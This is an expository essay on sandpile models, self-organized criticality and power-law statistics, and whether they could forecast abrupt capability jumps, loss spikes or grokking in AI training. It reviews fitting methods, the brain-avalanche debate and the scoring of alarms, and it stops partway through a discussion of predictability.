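# Can sandpile models of criticality forecast abrupt capability jumps in AI training?

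## The sandpile model and the argument for applying it to AI training

Sandpile models are simple computer models of systems that build up stress slowly and release it in bursts. Grains fall one at a time on a grid, and a site that holds too many passes some to its neighbours, which may then overflow too. Eventually the grid reaches a state in which the next grain may do nothing or may start a slide that crosses the whole grid. Self-organized criticality (SOC) is the tendency of some slowly driven systems to reach such a state and stay there without anyone adjusting them. Since 1987 researchers have applied the idea to earthquakes, solar flares, forest fires and brain activity, and they have argued for almost as long about how many of these it fits.

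AI training also has bursts. Progress is mostly gradual, but a model's error sometimes jumps and then falls back, and an ability missing for most of a training run, or from every smaller model, sometimes appears within a short interval. If these events behaved like sandpile avalanches, a developer could use counts of the common small ones to estimate how often to expect a large one.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the changes are abrupt, that their sizes are heavy-tailed, and that the system has organized itself to a critical point. Heavy-tailed means that very large changes are far more common than a bell curve or an exponential would allow. A critical point is the boundary between a regime where disturbances die out and one where they grow. The third claim is the most demanding, and the other two don't establish it. A light switch changes abruptly without heavy-tailed sizes or a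 critical point, and many things have heavy-tailed sizes that don't come from a critical point.

### The rules of the pile

Three physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, introduced the model. In the version that Manna (2025), in *Describing Self-organized Criticality as a continuous phase transition*, sets out, each site of a square grid holds a whole number of grains, its height, and the grid starts empty. The rules are these:

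1. Drop one grain on a site chosen at random.
2. If a site holds four grains or more, it topples: it loses four and sends one to each of its four neighbours.
3. If that brings a neighbour to four, the neighbour topples too, and so on until every site holds three or fewer.
4. A site on the edge lacks a neighbour on one side (a corner lacks two), and a grain sent that way leaves the grid for good.
5. Only when all toppling has stopped does the next grain fall.

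The chain of topplings that one grain sets off is called an avalanche, and its size is the number of topplings in it. When several sites are over the limit at once, the grid ends in the same state whatever order they topple in. Deepak Dhar showed this in 1990, according to *The Abelian Sandpile*, the Santa Fe Institute's online version of the model. The threshold of four does not need tuning either, since a higher threshold only shifts all the heights up with it.

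A grid of nine sites is small enough to work through by hand. Each site starts with three grains, the most a stable site can hold, and then one more lands on the centre.

| Round | Sites that topple | Heights afterwards, row by row | Grains lost over the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain lands | none yet | 3 3 3 / 3 4 3 / 3 3 3 | 0 |
| 1 | the centre | 3 4 3 / 4 0 4 / 3 4 3 | 0 |
| 2 | the four side sites | 5 0 5 / 0 4 0 / 5 0 5 | 4 |
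| 3 | the four corners and the centre again | 1 3 1 / 3 0 3 / 1 3 1 | 8 |

That makes 10 topplings and 12 lost grains, leaving 16 of the 28 grains on the grid. A second grain dropped on the centre raises the height there from 0 to 1, and nothing topples. Nothing topples after the third or fourth grain either, but the fifth brings the centre back to four and starts an avalanche of 6 topplings. Each push was identical, but its effect depended on the arrangement of grains left by earlier avalanches.

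Lupercio and Shkolnikov (2026), in *Symmetry emergence in Self-organized criticality*, study very large grids that start, like this one, with three grains everywhere. Such a state cannot last, because every site is one grain short of toppling. As Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) argued in *Self-organized criticality*, any push then spreads from neighbour to neighbour through the whole lattice. The pile keeps losing grains until enough sites can take a grain without toppling to stop a disturbance from spreading without limit.

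An empty grid approaches the same condition from below. At first, nearly every grain stays where it lands. The average height rises and the avalanches grow until, on average, as many grains fall off the edge as land on the grid. On a very large grid, the average height is then 17/8, or 2.125. This is well below three, so not every site in a critical pile is one grain away from toppling.

In this steady state, avalanches occur in every size the grid has room for. Bak and his co-authors measured them in 1987 on a grid of 50 by 50 sites, and on logarithmic axes the counts fell along a straight line over two orders of magnitude. Such a line indicates a power law, in which the probability density of size s falls as s to the power minus τ. The exponent τ was 0.98 on this grid and 1.35 in a three-dimensional version. The line bent downwards at the largest sizes. This bend marks the cutoff, the size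 above which the power law no longer holds because the grid is finite, and its position changed with the size of the grid.

### Self-organized or tuned

Several features of the rules work together here. The drive is slow, adding one grain at a time with a wait after each. Each site has a threshold, so stress accumulates instead of leaking away. Relaxation is fast compared with the drive, so avalanches don't overlap. There is also feedback, because large avalanches carry grains off the grid and make further large ones less likely, while quiet periods let the grains build up again.

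Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, give a similar list of ingredients and conjecture that a system with thresholds, avalanches and a drive much slower than its relaxation will show SOC. They are not certain that the list is complete. Some models that seem to have these ingredients, such as one of forest fires, do not scale as they should.

Buendía, di Santo and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback mechanisms for self-organization to the edge of a phase transition*, reduce the feedback to two equations. Let E be the average number of grains per site and ρ the share of sites that are toppling:

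dρ/dt = (a + ωE)ρ − bρ²

dE/dt = h − ερ

Here h is the rate at which grains arrive, ε is the rate at which toppling removes them, and a, b and ω are constants, where a is negative. In the first equation, activity grows when there are many grains and fades when there are few, and the switch happens at the critical point, E = −a/ω. In the second, grains accumulate while the pile is quiet and drain away while it is active. When neither quantity is changing, ρ equals h/ε and E equals (bh/ε − a)/ω. If h is very small compared with ε, h/ε approaches zero and E approaches −a/ω, so the pile settles at its critical point without anyone tuning E to that value.

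Self-organized criticality (SOC) differs from a tuned phase transition, in which an abrupt change occurs when an outside quantity passes a particular value. A magnet loses its magnetism at one temperature, for example, and an experimenter who wants to see this happen has to set that temperature. The sandpile also needs tuning if its edges are sealed and the number of grains is fixed. Buendía and colleagues describe how toppling then dies out if there are too few grains and never stops if there are too many, with critical behaviour only at the density in between. With the same toppling rule, a pile that has open edges and gains grains slowly reaches the critical point without tuning. *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality*, by Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues, presents the origin of SOC in the same way.

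Forecasters need different information for tuned transitions and SOC systems. For a tuned transition, they need to know the critical value and track the quantity approaching it. There may be only one event, and its size need not be related to any earlier event. An SOC system is already at the critical point, so there is no approach to track. It produces events repeatedly, and forecasters need to learn how the sizes of those events are distributed. An observer cannot tell from one abrupt change which kind of system produced it.

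### The branching process

A simpler model gives the arithmetic of avalanches without a grid. Francis Galton and Henry William Watson devised it in the nineteenth century to study how families die out, and Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, apply it to earthquakes. One event triggers a random number of further events, each of these does the same independently, and the average number that one event triggers is the branching ratio, m. The first event leads on average to m events in the next generation, m² in the one after, and so on. For m below 1 the average avalanche therefore has size

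1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

The average avalanche size is 2 when the branching ratio m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. At m = 1, every avalanche still dies out, but the average size is infinite. Above 1, an avalanche has some chance of never ending.

At m = 1, the distribution of sizes is a power law with exponent 3/2. Corral and Font-Clos derive this for the case where each event has two chances to trigger another and each chance succeeds with probability p, so that m = 2p. Each possible family tree of s events has probability p^(s−1) × (1 − p)^(s+1), and the number of different trees of that size is close to 4^s / (√π × s^(3/2)). When m = 1, p is 1/2 and each tree has probability 4^(−s). Multiplying this by the number of trees cancels the 4^s, so the probability of size s is approximately s^(−3/2) / √π. Other rules for how many events each event triggers give the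 same exponent if the variance of that number is finite.

Below m = 1, the cancellation is incomplete and the power law holds only up to a cutoff, which is near 1/(1 − m)² in this example. The cutoff is about 100 at m = 0.9 and about 10,000 at m = 0.99. A system slightly below the critical point can therefore look critical to anyone who has not yet seen its largest events.

This model doesn't explain why m should be 1. Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley supplied the missing feedback in *Self-Organized Branching Processes* by limiting the number of generations and treating the last one as the edge of a pile. Before the next avalanche, p rises a little if the last one stopped short of the edge, and falls if two or more active sites reached it. In their simulations, p moved to one half whether it started above or below, then fluctuated around that value. Avalanche sizes followed the 3/2 law up to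 a cutoff that grew with the number of generations.

The branching process assumes that no site topples more than once, but on a real grid a site can topple again, as the centre did in the nine-site example. The exponent 3/2 therefore applies to an idealized pile without repeat topplings, and a two-dimensional sandpile may have a different one.

### The vocabulary of training

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes batches of examples, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly after each batch. The loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and the changes are meant to lower it. The gradient is how fast the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, which gives the direction in which to adjust them. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. A checkpoint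 is a copy of the parameters saved during training, which lets researchers test the model as it was at that point. Model scale means the number of parameters, though people often use the term for the amount of data and computation as well.

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss, usually followed by recovery. Grokking is a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples. An emergent ability is one at which smaller models perform near chance and larger models perform well above chance. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such breakthroughs with the smooth improvement described by scaling laws, which are formulas linking performance to scale. The broader term capability jump covers any gain in measured ability much larger than the preceding trend implies, whether within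 one training run or between models.

Loss spikes and grokking occur within a single training run, where each batch might be the equivalent of a falling grain. An emergent ability appears in a comparison between models that developers usually trained separately, so it is less clear what the pile would be, or what would carry stress from one model to the next.

### The forecasting argument

Forecasting capability jumps from a sandpile model takes four premises:

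1. Abrupt events in training are avalanches of a self-organized critical system.
2. Their sizes therefore follow one power law up to a cutoff.
3. The frequent small events therefore reveal how often large ones occur.
4. The size of an event tracks capability.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) suggests something close to premise 1, that training may organize itself into a critical state. Its companion paper, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026), reports SOC at the moment of grokking. A power law alone is not enough to establish the premise. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026), which looks for SOC in how people draft essays, requires three kinds of evidence together: statistics that have no characteristic size, or whose cutoff shifts with the size of the system; cascades over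 a broad range of scales; and signs that the system's own dynamics correct its distance from the critical state. The third is the hardest to produce without SOC. If x is the distance from the critical state, the average next change in x should be close to −κx for some positive κ, so that a system displaced in either direction drifts back.

Several findings would count against premise 1. If loss spikes appear only above a certain learning rate, someone is tuning the system, knowingly or not. If a disturbed run stays where the disturbance put it, there is no restoring feedback. A spike caused directly by one corrupted batch, without a chain of threshold events, is not an avalanche. The drive also needs checking, because training applies each update whether or not the effects of the last one have finished, and a sandpile driven that way acquires a characteristic avalanche size. Tsunamis show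 why the drive matters. Their sizes follow a power law, but Corral and Font-Clos rule out SOC as the cause because earthquakes, landslides and meteorites drive them violently rather than slowly.

Premise 2 would fail if the events had a typical size, if different mechanisms governed small and large ones, or if the cutoff stayed fixed as the models grew. Distinguishing a real power law from similar distributions requires separate statistical methods. But even where SOC is not in doubt, the "therefore" in the premise is weaker than it looks. According to Buendía and colleagues, the original sandpile does not follow a single clean power law, though versions with some randomness in the toppling do. They also describe self-organized bistability, a close relative of SOC in which the same feedback acts on a discontinuous transition instead of a continuous one. Its avalanches also follow a power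 law, but it produces some outbursts far larger than that law would predict, so a forecast fitted to the small events would be badly wrong about the largest ones.

Seismology shows how premise 3 could be useful. For every 100 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, a region has about 10 of magnitude 4 or more and one of magnitude 5 or more, so seismologists can use a few years of small tremors to roughly estimate the rate of damaging ones. With an exponent of 3/2, the number of events above a given size falls as one over the square root of that size. A thousand events of size 10 or more would then imply about 100 of size 1,000 or more, and 10 of size 100,000 or more. If the exponent were 2, the same thousand events would imply 10 of size 1,000 or more and 0.1 of size 100,000 or more. An error of one half in the exponent would therefore change the estimate for the largest size by a factor of 100.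 If the cutoff were at 10,000, there would be almost no events of size 100,000 or more under either exponent.

The argument predicts how often jumps occur, but not when the next one will come. Runchey makes the same point in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, where he describes SOC as a reason to study the distribution of jumps and give up on predicting the path. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias argues similarly that one large gain in AI research, like one large earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of the distribution.

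The direct way to refute premise 3 is to fit a distribution to the small events in one set of training runs, use it to predict the number of large events in another set, and find the prediction wrong by more than chance allows. The premise would also fail if the distribution changed during training, because earlier small events would then be a poor guide to later large ones. The premise could be true without SOC, just as an insurer can extrapolate from small claims to large ones without a theory of either. SOC would add a reason to trust the fitted distribution beyond the largest event on record, and an account of where it should stop applying.

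Premise 4 links events inside a network to what the network can do. In the sandpile, an avalanche's size has one agreed meaning, the number of topplings. In training, size might mean the height of a loss spike, the extent of a disturbance in the gradient, or the gain on a test, and these need not rise and fall together. The choice of measure can also determine whether the distribution has a heavy tail. Earthquakes follow a power law when measured by energy but an exponential distribution when measured by magnitude, because each one-point increase in magnitude multiplies the energy by about 32. Accuracy on a test cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points, so no gain can be a thousand times larger than a one-point gain. Zhao and colleagues also note that some researchers attribute apparent breakthroughs to scoring thresholds and find that they look more gradual under a continuous measure.

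Researchers can test premise 4 fairly simply with checkpoints. They can measure the model's abilities just before and just after each large event, and compare the change with the change over quiet periods of the same length. If the two are about equal, or if the biggest gains in ability occur when the loss and gradients show nothing unusual, then event size is a poor indicator of changes in capability, even if event sizes fit a power law well.

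## Heavy-tailed size distributions and how to test for them

Forecasting rare large events from common small ones depends on the tail, or upper end, of the size distribution. With an exponential tail, each fixed increase in size divides the number of events by the same factor. If a tenth of the events that reach size 10 also reach size 20, a tenth of those reach size 30. With a power law, the number of events falls by the same factor each time the size is multiplied by a fixed amount. If a tenth of the events that reach size 10 also reach size 100, a tenth of those reach size 1,000. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Its tail is also heavy, but each time the size is multiplied by the same amount, the number of events falls by a larger factor than before.

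Researchers usually compare these shapes on a complementary cumulative plot, which gives, for every size x, the share of events at least that large. For a power law that starts at a lower bound x_min and has exponent τ, this share is

P(x) = (x / x_min)^(−(τ − 1)).

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −(τ − 1), so a slope of −0.5 means τ is 1.5. On the same axes, an exponential curves downward more and more steeply, while a lognormal curves gently.

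The exponent also determines whether an average is useful. If τ is 2 or less, a pure power law has an infinite mean, and the sample average tends to keep rising as events accumulate. The critical branching process is in this range because its exponent is 3/2.

The size of the largest event, or record, grows with the number of events at very different rates under the three tails. The typical record in n events is roughly the size x that one event is expected to reach, so n × P(x) = 1. For a power law, this gives a record of x_min × n^(1/(τ − 1)). The table shows how much the typical record grows when the number of events rises a hundredfold, and then a hundredfold again. In the lognormal row, σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the size.

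| Tail | From 100 to 10,000 events | From 10,000 to 1,000,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, τ = 1.5 | 10,000 times | 10,000 times |
| Power law, τ = 2.5 | about 22 times | about 22 times |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | about 16 times | about 8 times |
| Exponential | 2 times | 1.5 times |

A cutoff stops this growth. With τ = 1.5 and a cutoff at 10,000 times the lower bound, the record stalls after roughly 100 events. It is also not easy to distinguish a lognormal from a power law by how the record grows. In the lognormal row, the record grows almost as fast up to 10,000 events as it does for the power law with exponent 2.5, and the two clearly separate only later.

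### Fitting a power law

The obvious way to measure the exponent, fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, can give a value that is far off. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested this method on 10,000 artificial values from a power law with exponent 2.5. It gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on the width of the bins, and the error estimates did not reveal the problem. The paper proposed a different procedure, which many later studies of avalanches follow.

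It estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed sizes most probable:

τ̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Here the x_i are the n sizes at or above the lower bound. The standard error is about (τ̂ − 1)/√n. Suppose five events have sizes 1, 2, 2, 4 and 16 and the lower bound is 1. The logarithms add up to 5.55, so the estimate is 1.90, with a standard error of 0.40. This estimate is far too uncertain for a forecast, and Clauset and colleagues recommend at least 50 events. On their artificial data, the method gave an estimate of 2.50.

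The formula applies to continuous sizes, and whole-number counts need a slightly different version. It also assumes that sizes have no upper limit, and it cannot return an exponent of 1 or less. Bak and his co-authors reported an exponent of 0.98 for their small sandpile, which is possible only because the grid limits the largest avalanche. A proper fit would have to include that limit.

Few real quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values, so a fit must also estimate the lower bound above which the power law holds. If the bound is too low, events that don't follow the power law distort the exponent, and if it is too high, the fit discards usable data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible bound and keep the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves. In a deliberately difficult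 trial, they needed about 1,000 events above the bound to estimate it well.

A power-law exponent can be fitted to any set of numbers, even numbers drawn from an exponential distribution, so the next step is to check whether the fit is plausible. Clauset and colleagues generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law (about 2,500 for a p-value accurate to two decimal places) and fit each one afresh. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs. They reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A high p-value means only that the data are consistent with a power law, and another distribution may fit just as well.

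The procedure therefore ends by comparing the power law with each rival distribution. It calculates how probable the data are under each of the two and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The sign of the result shows which distribution fits better, and a further test estimates whether chance could have produced that sign.

Clauset and colleagues applied these tests to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the plausibility check, but the power law fit clearly better than every alternative in only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. They could almost never rule out the lognormal. For earthquakes, forest fires and solar flares, all standard examples of SOC, a power law with a cutoff fit clearly better than one without. A finite system should have a cutoff, so this result doesn't count against SOC.

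### Few events or a narrow range

With 100 events or fewer, the procedure often cannot distinguish between power-law, lognormal and exponential tails. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from each distribution. All three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes and, on average, passed the plausibility check for a power law.

Only events above the lower bound count towards the sample, and they can be a small fraction of the data. Clauset and colleagues had records of 211 electrical blackouts in the United States, but only 59 were above the bound, too few to show reliably that a power law fits better than even an exponential. In his study of essay writing, Mikhaylovskiy had almost 5.3 million bursts of typing, but only 1,086 of them, or 0.02%, were in the fitted tail, and a lognormal was still plausible.

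When sizes span a narrow range, a lognormal can be hard to tell from a power law, even with many events. On logarithmic axes, the slope of a lognormal density at size x is −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. Over a tenfold range of sizes, the slope changes by 2.3/σ², which is 0.58 when σ is 2 and 0.14 when σ is 4. Over one or two tenfold ranges, a wide lognormal is therefore very close to a straight line, which is the shape of a power law on these axes.

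How much the exact form of the distribution matters depends on the purpose. Clauset and colleagues point out that a network engineer planning for overloads may only need to know that the tail is heavy. The form matters more when forecasting events far larger than any on record, because two distributions that fit the available data equally well can lead to enormously different forecasts.

### Tests for a critical point

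Even strong evidence for a power law would not establish its cause. The theory of critical points also predicts relations between several measurements, and these are less likely to hold by coincidence.

One of them is finite-size scaling, which checks whether the cutoff grows as a fixed power of the system's size. If L is the width of a sandpile, the density of avalanche sizes should have the form

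p(s, L) = s^(−τ) × G(s / L^D),

where G is the same function for every L and falls towards zero at large values. Doubling the width then multiplies the cutoff by 2^D. To test this, researchers plot s^τ × p(s, L) against s / L^D for several widths and see whether the curves fall on top of one another, a result they call data collapse. It requires systems of different sizes.

Mikhaylovskiy applied such a test to real essays, grouped by length. He measured how the similarity in meaning between words fades as the distance between them grows. This similarity had a typical range of about 37 words in the group of shortest essays and about 71 in the group of longest. Rescaling the distances with an exponent of D = 0.44 reduced the mismatch between the groups' curves by about 55%. When he left out one group at a time, D varied between 0.36 and 0.57, so the increase in range with essay length is better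 established than the value of the exponent.

Sethna, Dahmen and Myers, in *Crackling noise*, explain why collapse is more informative than the slope of a line. They model a magnet as a grid of small regions that all start pointing down. Each region flips up when the combined push from an outside field, its neighbours and a random local field becomes positive. If the local fields vary a lot, regions flip almost independently and every avalanche of flips is small. If they vary little, one avalanche flips most of the magnet. At one level of variation in between, each flip triggers one more on average, and avalanches occur in every size.

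The sizes follow a power law exactly only at that critical amount of disorder. Near it, avalanche sizes can span six orders of magnitude and appear to follow a power law, but with an exponent that still differs from the true one. The scaling function fits well even much further from the critical disorder.

This magnet is at a critical point only because someone sets the disorder to the right value, so even a perfect collapse would not establish SOC. In an earthquake fault, by contrast, the continental plates drive the fault very slowly, which automatically keeps the force across it close to the critical value. Sethna and colleagues count this as an example of SOC.

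The crackling-noise relation links the sizes of avalanches to their durations. Suppose that sizes have exponent τ, durations have exponent α, and the average size of an avalanche of duration T grows as T^γ. If size follows duration closely, the avalanches that last longer than T are the same ones that are larger than about T^γ. The share of the former falls as T^(−(α − 1)) and the share of the latter as T^(−γ(τ − 1)). These must match, so

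γ = (α − 1) / (τ − 1).

In the critical branching process, τ is 3/2 and α is 2, which gives γ = 2. A related test compares how avalanches of different durations rise and fall. Dividing the time axis by the duration T and the height by T^(γ − 1) should make the average profiles of long and short avalanches coincide. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to signals in artificial neural networks.

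However, the derivation above needs only two power laws and a close link between size and duration, and processes without a critical point can also produce these.

### Power laws from other causes

Random multiplication is one of the simplest ways to produce a heavy-tailed distribution. If a quantity changes by a random percentage at each step, its logarithm changes by random additions, and after many steps the quantity is approximately lognormal. Adding a minimum size can turn the lognormal into a power law. Suppose a firm doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 each year, but can never fall below size 1. In the long run, the share of firms at or above size x halves each time x doubles. That share is therefore 1/x, a power law with τ = 2. Changing the chance of doubling to 1/4 gives τ = 2.58. This power law arises without avalanches, because no firm's change in size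 triggers a change in another.

Pooling dissimilar cases can have the same effect. Suppose event sizes in each training run have an exponential tail, e^(−λx), and λ varies across runs according to an exponential distribution with mean 1. The share of all pooled events of size x or larger is then the average of e^(−λx) over the runs, which is 1/(1 + x). For large x this is again a power law with τ = 2, even though no individual run has a power-law tail.

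Physicists have met this problem with Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. In a text that follows the law, the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, and the third appears a third as often. Mora and Bialek (2010), in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?*, argued that Zipf's law is in a precise sense a signature of criticality. This argument made the law's appearance in recordings of nerve cells look significant.

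In *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013) then obtained Zipf's law from units that don't interact. In their simplest model, each of 100 units is either up or down, and a hidden variable that changes over time biases all of them together. The units produce a few patterns very often when the bias is strong, and an enormous number of patterns, each very rarely, when it is weak. For any bias, the number of typical patterns is roughly one divided by the probability of each, so a broad mix of biases yields Zipf's law.

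The spread of the hidden variable hardly mattered as long as it was large enough. Zipf's law failed at a standard deviation of 0.1 but held at 1 and at 100. Schwab and colleagues also looked at a single motion-sensitive nerve cell in a blowfly. Its firing patterns nearly followed the law, and so did those of a simulated cell that fired randomly at a rate set by the same moving image, with a short recovery time. They suggest changing the spread of the suspected hidden variable in an experiment to see whether the law disappears.

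Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, propose holding the hidden variable fixed instead. English words as a whole follow Zipf's law, but most individual parts of speech, including nouns, do not. Combining them covers the full range of word frequencies because the mixture includes a few common conjunctions and many rare nouns. Differences between parts of speech account for 58% of the variance in the logarithm of word frequency.

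A real critical point may not produce an observable Zipf's law. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) finds that in models where every unit interacts with every other, fluctuations at the critical point are too small to produce one, except perhaps in the far tail.

The same checks apply to AI training. If the sizes of loss spikes pooled from many runs follow a power law, researchers need to check whether they still do among runs with the same learning rate and data set. A heavy tail could also come from the data, if rare and extreme training examples cause the largest spikes.

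### The dispute over brain avalanches

Neuroscientists have argued about these tests for two decades. In 2003 Beggs and Plenz found neuronal avalanches, which are bursts of activity between two silent periods, in slices and cultures of brain tissue. *Disentangling the critical signatures of neural activity* recounts that the avalanches' sizes and durations both followed power laws, with exponents close to those of the critical branching process.

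In *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?*, Touboul and Destexhe (2010) examined recordings from electrodes in the brains of awake cats. They counted an event whenever the voltage dipped past a threshold. Avalanche sizes looked like a power law with a high threshold but exponential with a low one. Shuffling the times of the dips, which destroys any chain of cause and effect between them, still produced a similar apparent power law. Thresholded random noise also looked like a power law on logarithmic axes, but it failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which a simulated network with known self-organized criticality passed.

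Defenders of brain criticality responded with stricter statistical tests. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* (Klaus, Yu and Plenz, 2011) compared the power law with rival distributions and reported finite-size scaling, in which only the area covered by the electrodes limited the size of the largest avalanche. *Microscale Neuronal Activity Collectively Drives Chaotic and Inflexible Dynamics at the Macroscale* reports that a power law fitted every data set from whole zebrafish brains better than a lognormal did.

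The critics then found non-critical systems that also passed most of the stricter tests. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe (2015) simulated the Brunel model, a standard network of spiking neurons, well away from any transition. They knew it was not critical because it recovered from disturbances within milliseconds, whereas a system near a critical point recovers slowly. Avalanche sizes and durations still followed power laws, with exponents of 1.42 and 2.11 respectively. The average avalanche profiles collapsed onto a single curve when rescaled, and the cutoff grew with the size of the network. Replacing the neurons with independent noisy units produced the same kind of power laws.

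The Brunel model did fail the crackling-noise relation. Its two exponents predict γ = 2.64, but the measured value was 1.50. But the result of even this test depends on how researchers fit the data. Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, repeated the analysis with the method of a prominent experimental study, which fits only avalanches below a chosen cutoff. For a range of cutoffs, both the Brunel model and the independent units satisfied the relation.

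Beggs (2022) gave an even simpler example in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, which defends the hypothesis. He simulated two billion coin flips, moving one step up for heads and one step down for tails, and treated each excursion from zero as an avalanche. Three heads followed by three tails make an avalanche with duration 6 and size 9, the sum of the heights after each flip. The exponents were 1.32 for size, 1.49 for duration and 1.50 for γ, and they satisfied the crackling-noise relation to within 2.9%. The avalanche profiles also collapsed onto a single curve.

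These values follow from the properties of random walks. The time a walk takes to return to its starting point has a power-law distribution with exponent 3/2. A walk that lasts T steps typically reaches a height of about √T, so the area under it grows as T^(3/2). The relation then gives a size exponent of 4/3.

Beggs argues that living networks differ from the coin in ways that experiments can detect. Drugs that interfere with the connections between neurons destroy the power laws, and in one experiment the power law began to return after researchers washed the drug out. Noise driving unconnected units would not respond this way. Brain activity also has a long memory, unlike coin flips, which are independent of each other. Beggs also cites experiments in which disturbed networks moved back towards the critical point, the kind of evidence that SOC requires.

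The drug experiments are good evidence against unconnected units. They are weaker evidence against a connected, non-critical network, such as the Brunel model in the state that Touboul and Destexhe studied, because changing its connections would alter its avalanches too. Beggs did find a transition in that model after switching off the outside noise. Activity died out most slowly when inhibitory connections were about three times as strong as excitatory ones. But this transition does not mean that the power laws that appear elsewhere in the model are critical. Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2023), in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, add that hidden variables that change over time can produce the signatures of critical avalanches over a broad range of settings.

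A training loss is also noisy, so counting a spike whenever it crosses a threshold could produce a power law from the noise alone. If the loss moved like a random walk around its trend, its excursions would have exponents near 4/3 and 3/2 even without any chain of events inside the network. Researchers can check for this by moving the threshold and shuffling the fluctuations. They can also restart the same run from a checkpoint, which is impossible with a living brain, and change one factor to see whether the large events still occur.

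## Whether large avalanches can be predicted

People who disagree about whether avalanches or earthquakes are predictable often have different kinds of forecast in mind, and the same system can be predictable in one sense and not in another. A rate forecast estimates how many events above a given size will occur over a long period. A timing forecast estimates when the next one will occur. An alarm warns that a large event is likely very soon, usually because something measurable has changed.

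Forecasting how often large avalanches occur requires only a size distribution that stays the same over time. To forecast when the next one will occur, we also need to know how the waiting times between them are distributed. If large avalanches are independent, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and the time since the last one does not help predict the next. Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy (2008), in *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems*, found roughly this pattern in a pile of steel beads. A large avalanche came once every 26 drops on average, so the chance of at least one in the next 26 drops was about 63%, however long the pile had been quiet. The inside of the pile changed before large avalanches, however, so an alarm was still possible.

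### Scoring an alarm

An alarm that is always on catches every large event, so the hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of large events that occur while the alarm is on, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet steps on which it is on. When large events are rare, the false-alarm rate is almost equal to the share of all time spent under alarm. A random alarm that is on 40% of the time catches about 40% of large events.

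Shnirman and Shapoval (2010), in *Variable predictability in deterministic dissipative sandpile*, combine the two costs by adding the share of events missed to the share of time under alarm. This sum, the loss, is 0 for a perfect alarm and about 1 for a random one. (It has nothing to do with the training loss of a neural network.)

Most predictors compute a score at each step and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives more hits but also more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen state before a large event scores higher than a randomly chosen quiet state. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

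Most alarms can be false even when a predictor scores well. Suppose one step in 10,000 brings a large event, and an alarm sounds before 90% of these events but also on 5% of quiet steps. Over a million steps, it catches 90 of 100 events and sounds falsely about 50,000 times, or more than 500 times for each event caught. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the response is to pause a machine, but not if it is to evacuate a city.

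An alarm should also predict better than a forecast based only on the usual time between large events. *Prediction of large events on a dynamical model of a fault* (Pepke, Carlson and Shaw, 1993) first measured how well such a forecast works in a mechanical model of an earthquake fault, then used the result as the benchmark for shorter-term methods.

### The argument that critical systems are unpredictable

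Bak and others argued that a critical system gives no useful warning of a large avalanche, because any grain may start an avalanche of any size and large avalanches begin the same way as small ones. In a 1997 paper in *Science*, Robert Geller, David Jackson, Yan Kagan and Francesco Mulargia applied this reasoning to earthquakes. They argued that any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one, and that whether it does depends on fine details of the stress in a large volume of rock, which nobody can measure.

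Other seismologists had built algorithms that raise an alarm when middle-sized earthquakes become more frequent, and reported that the algorithms worked. According to Shnirman and Shapoval, Geller and his co-authors replied that the algorithms hardly reflected the physics and that their success would fade.

The argument from criticality has a gap, because the chance of a large avalanche can vary over time even if any grain may start one. In a sandpile, the heights and the landing site of the next grain determine the next avalanche. Anyone who knew all the heights could simulate a grain landing on each site and calculate the exact chance of a large avalanche. This chance changes as the pile loads and unloads, as it did on the nine-site grid. The disagreement is therefore about how much an observer has to know, and whether a few rough measurements are enough.

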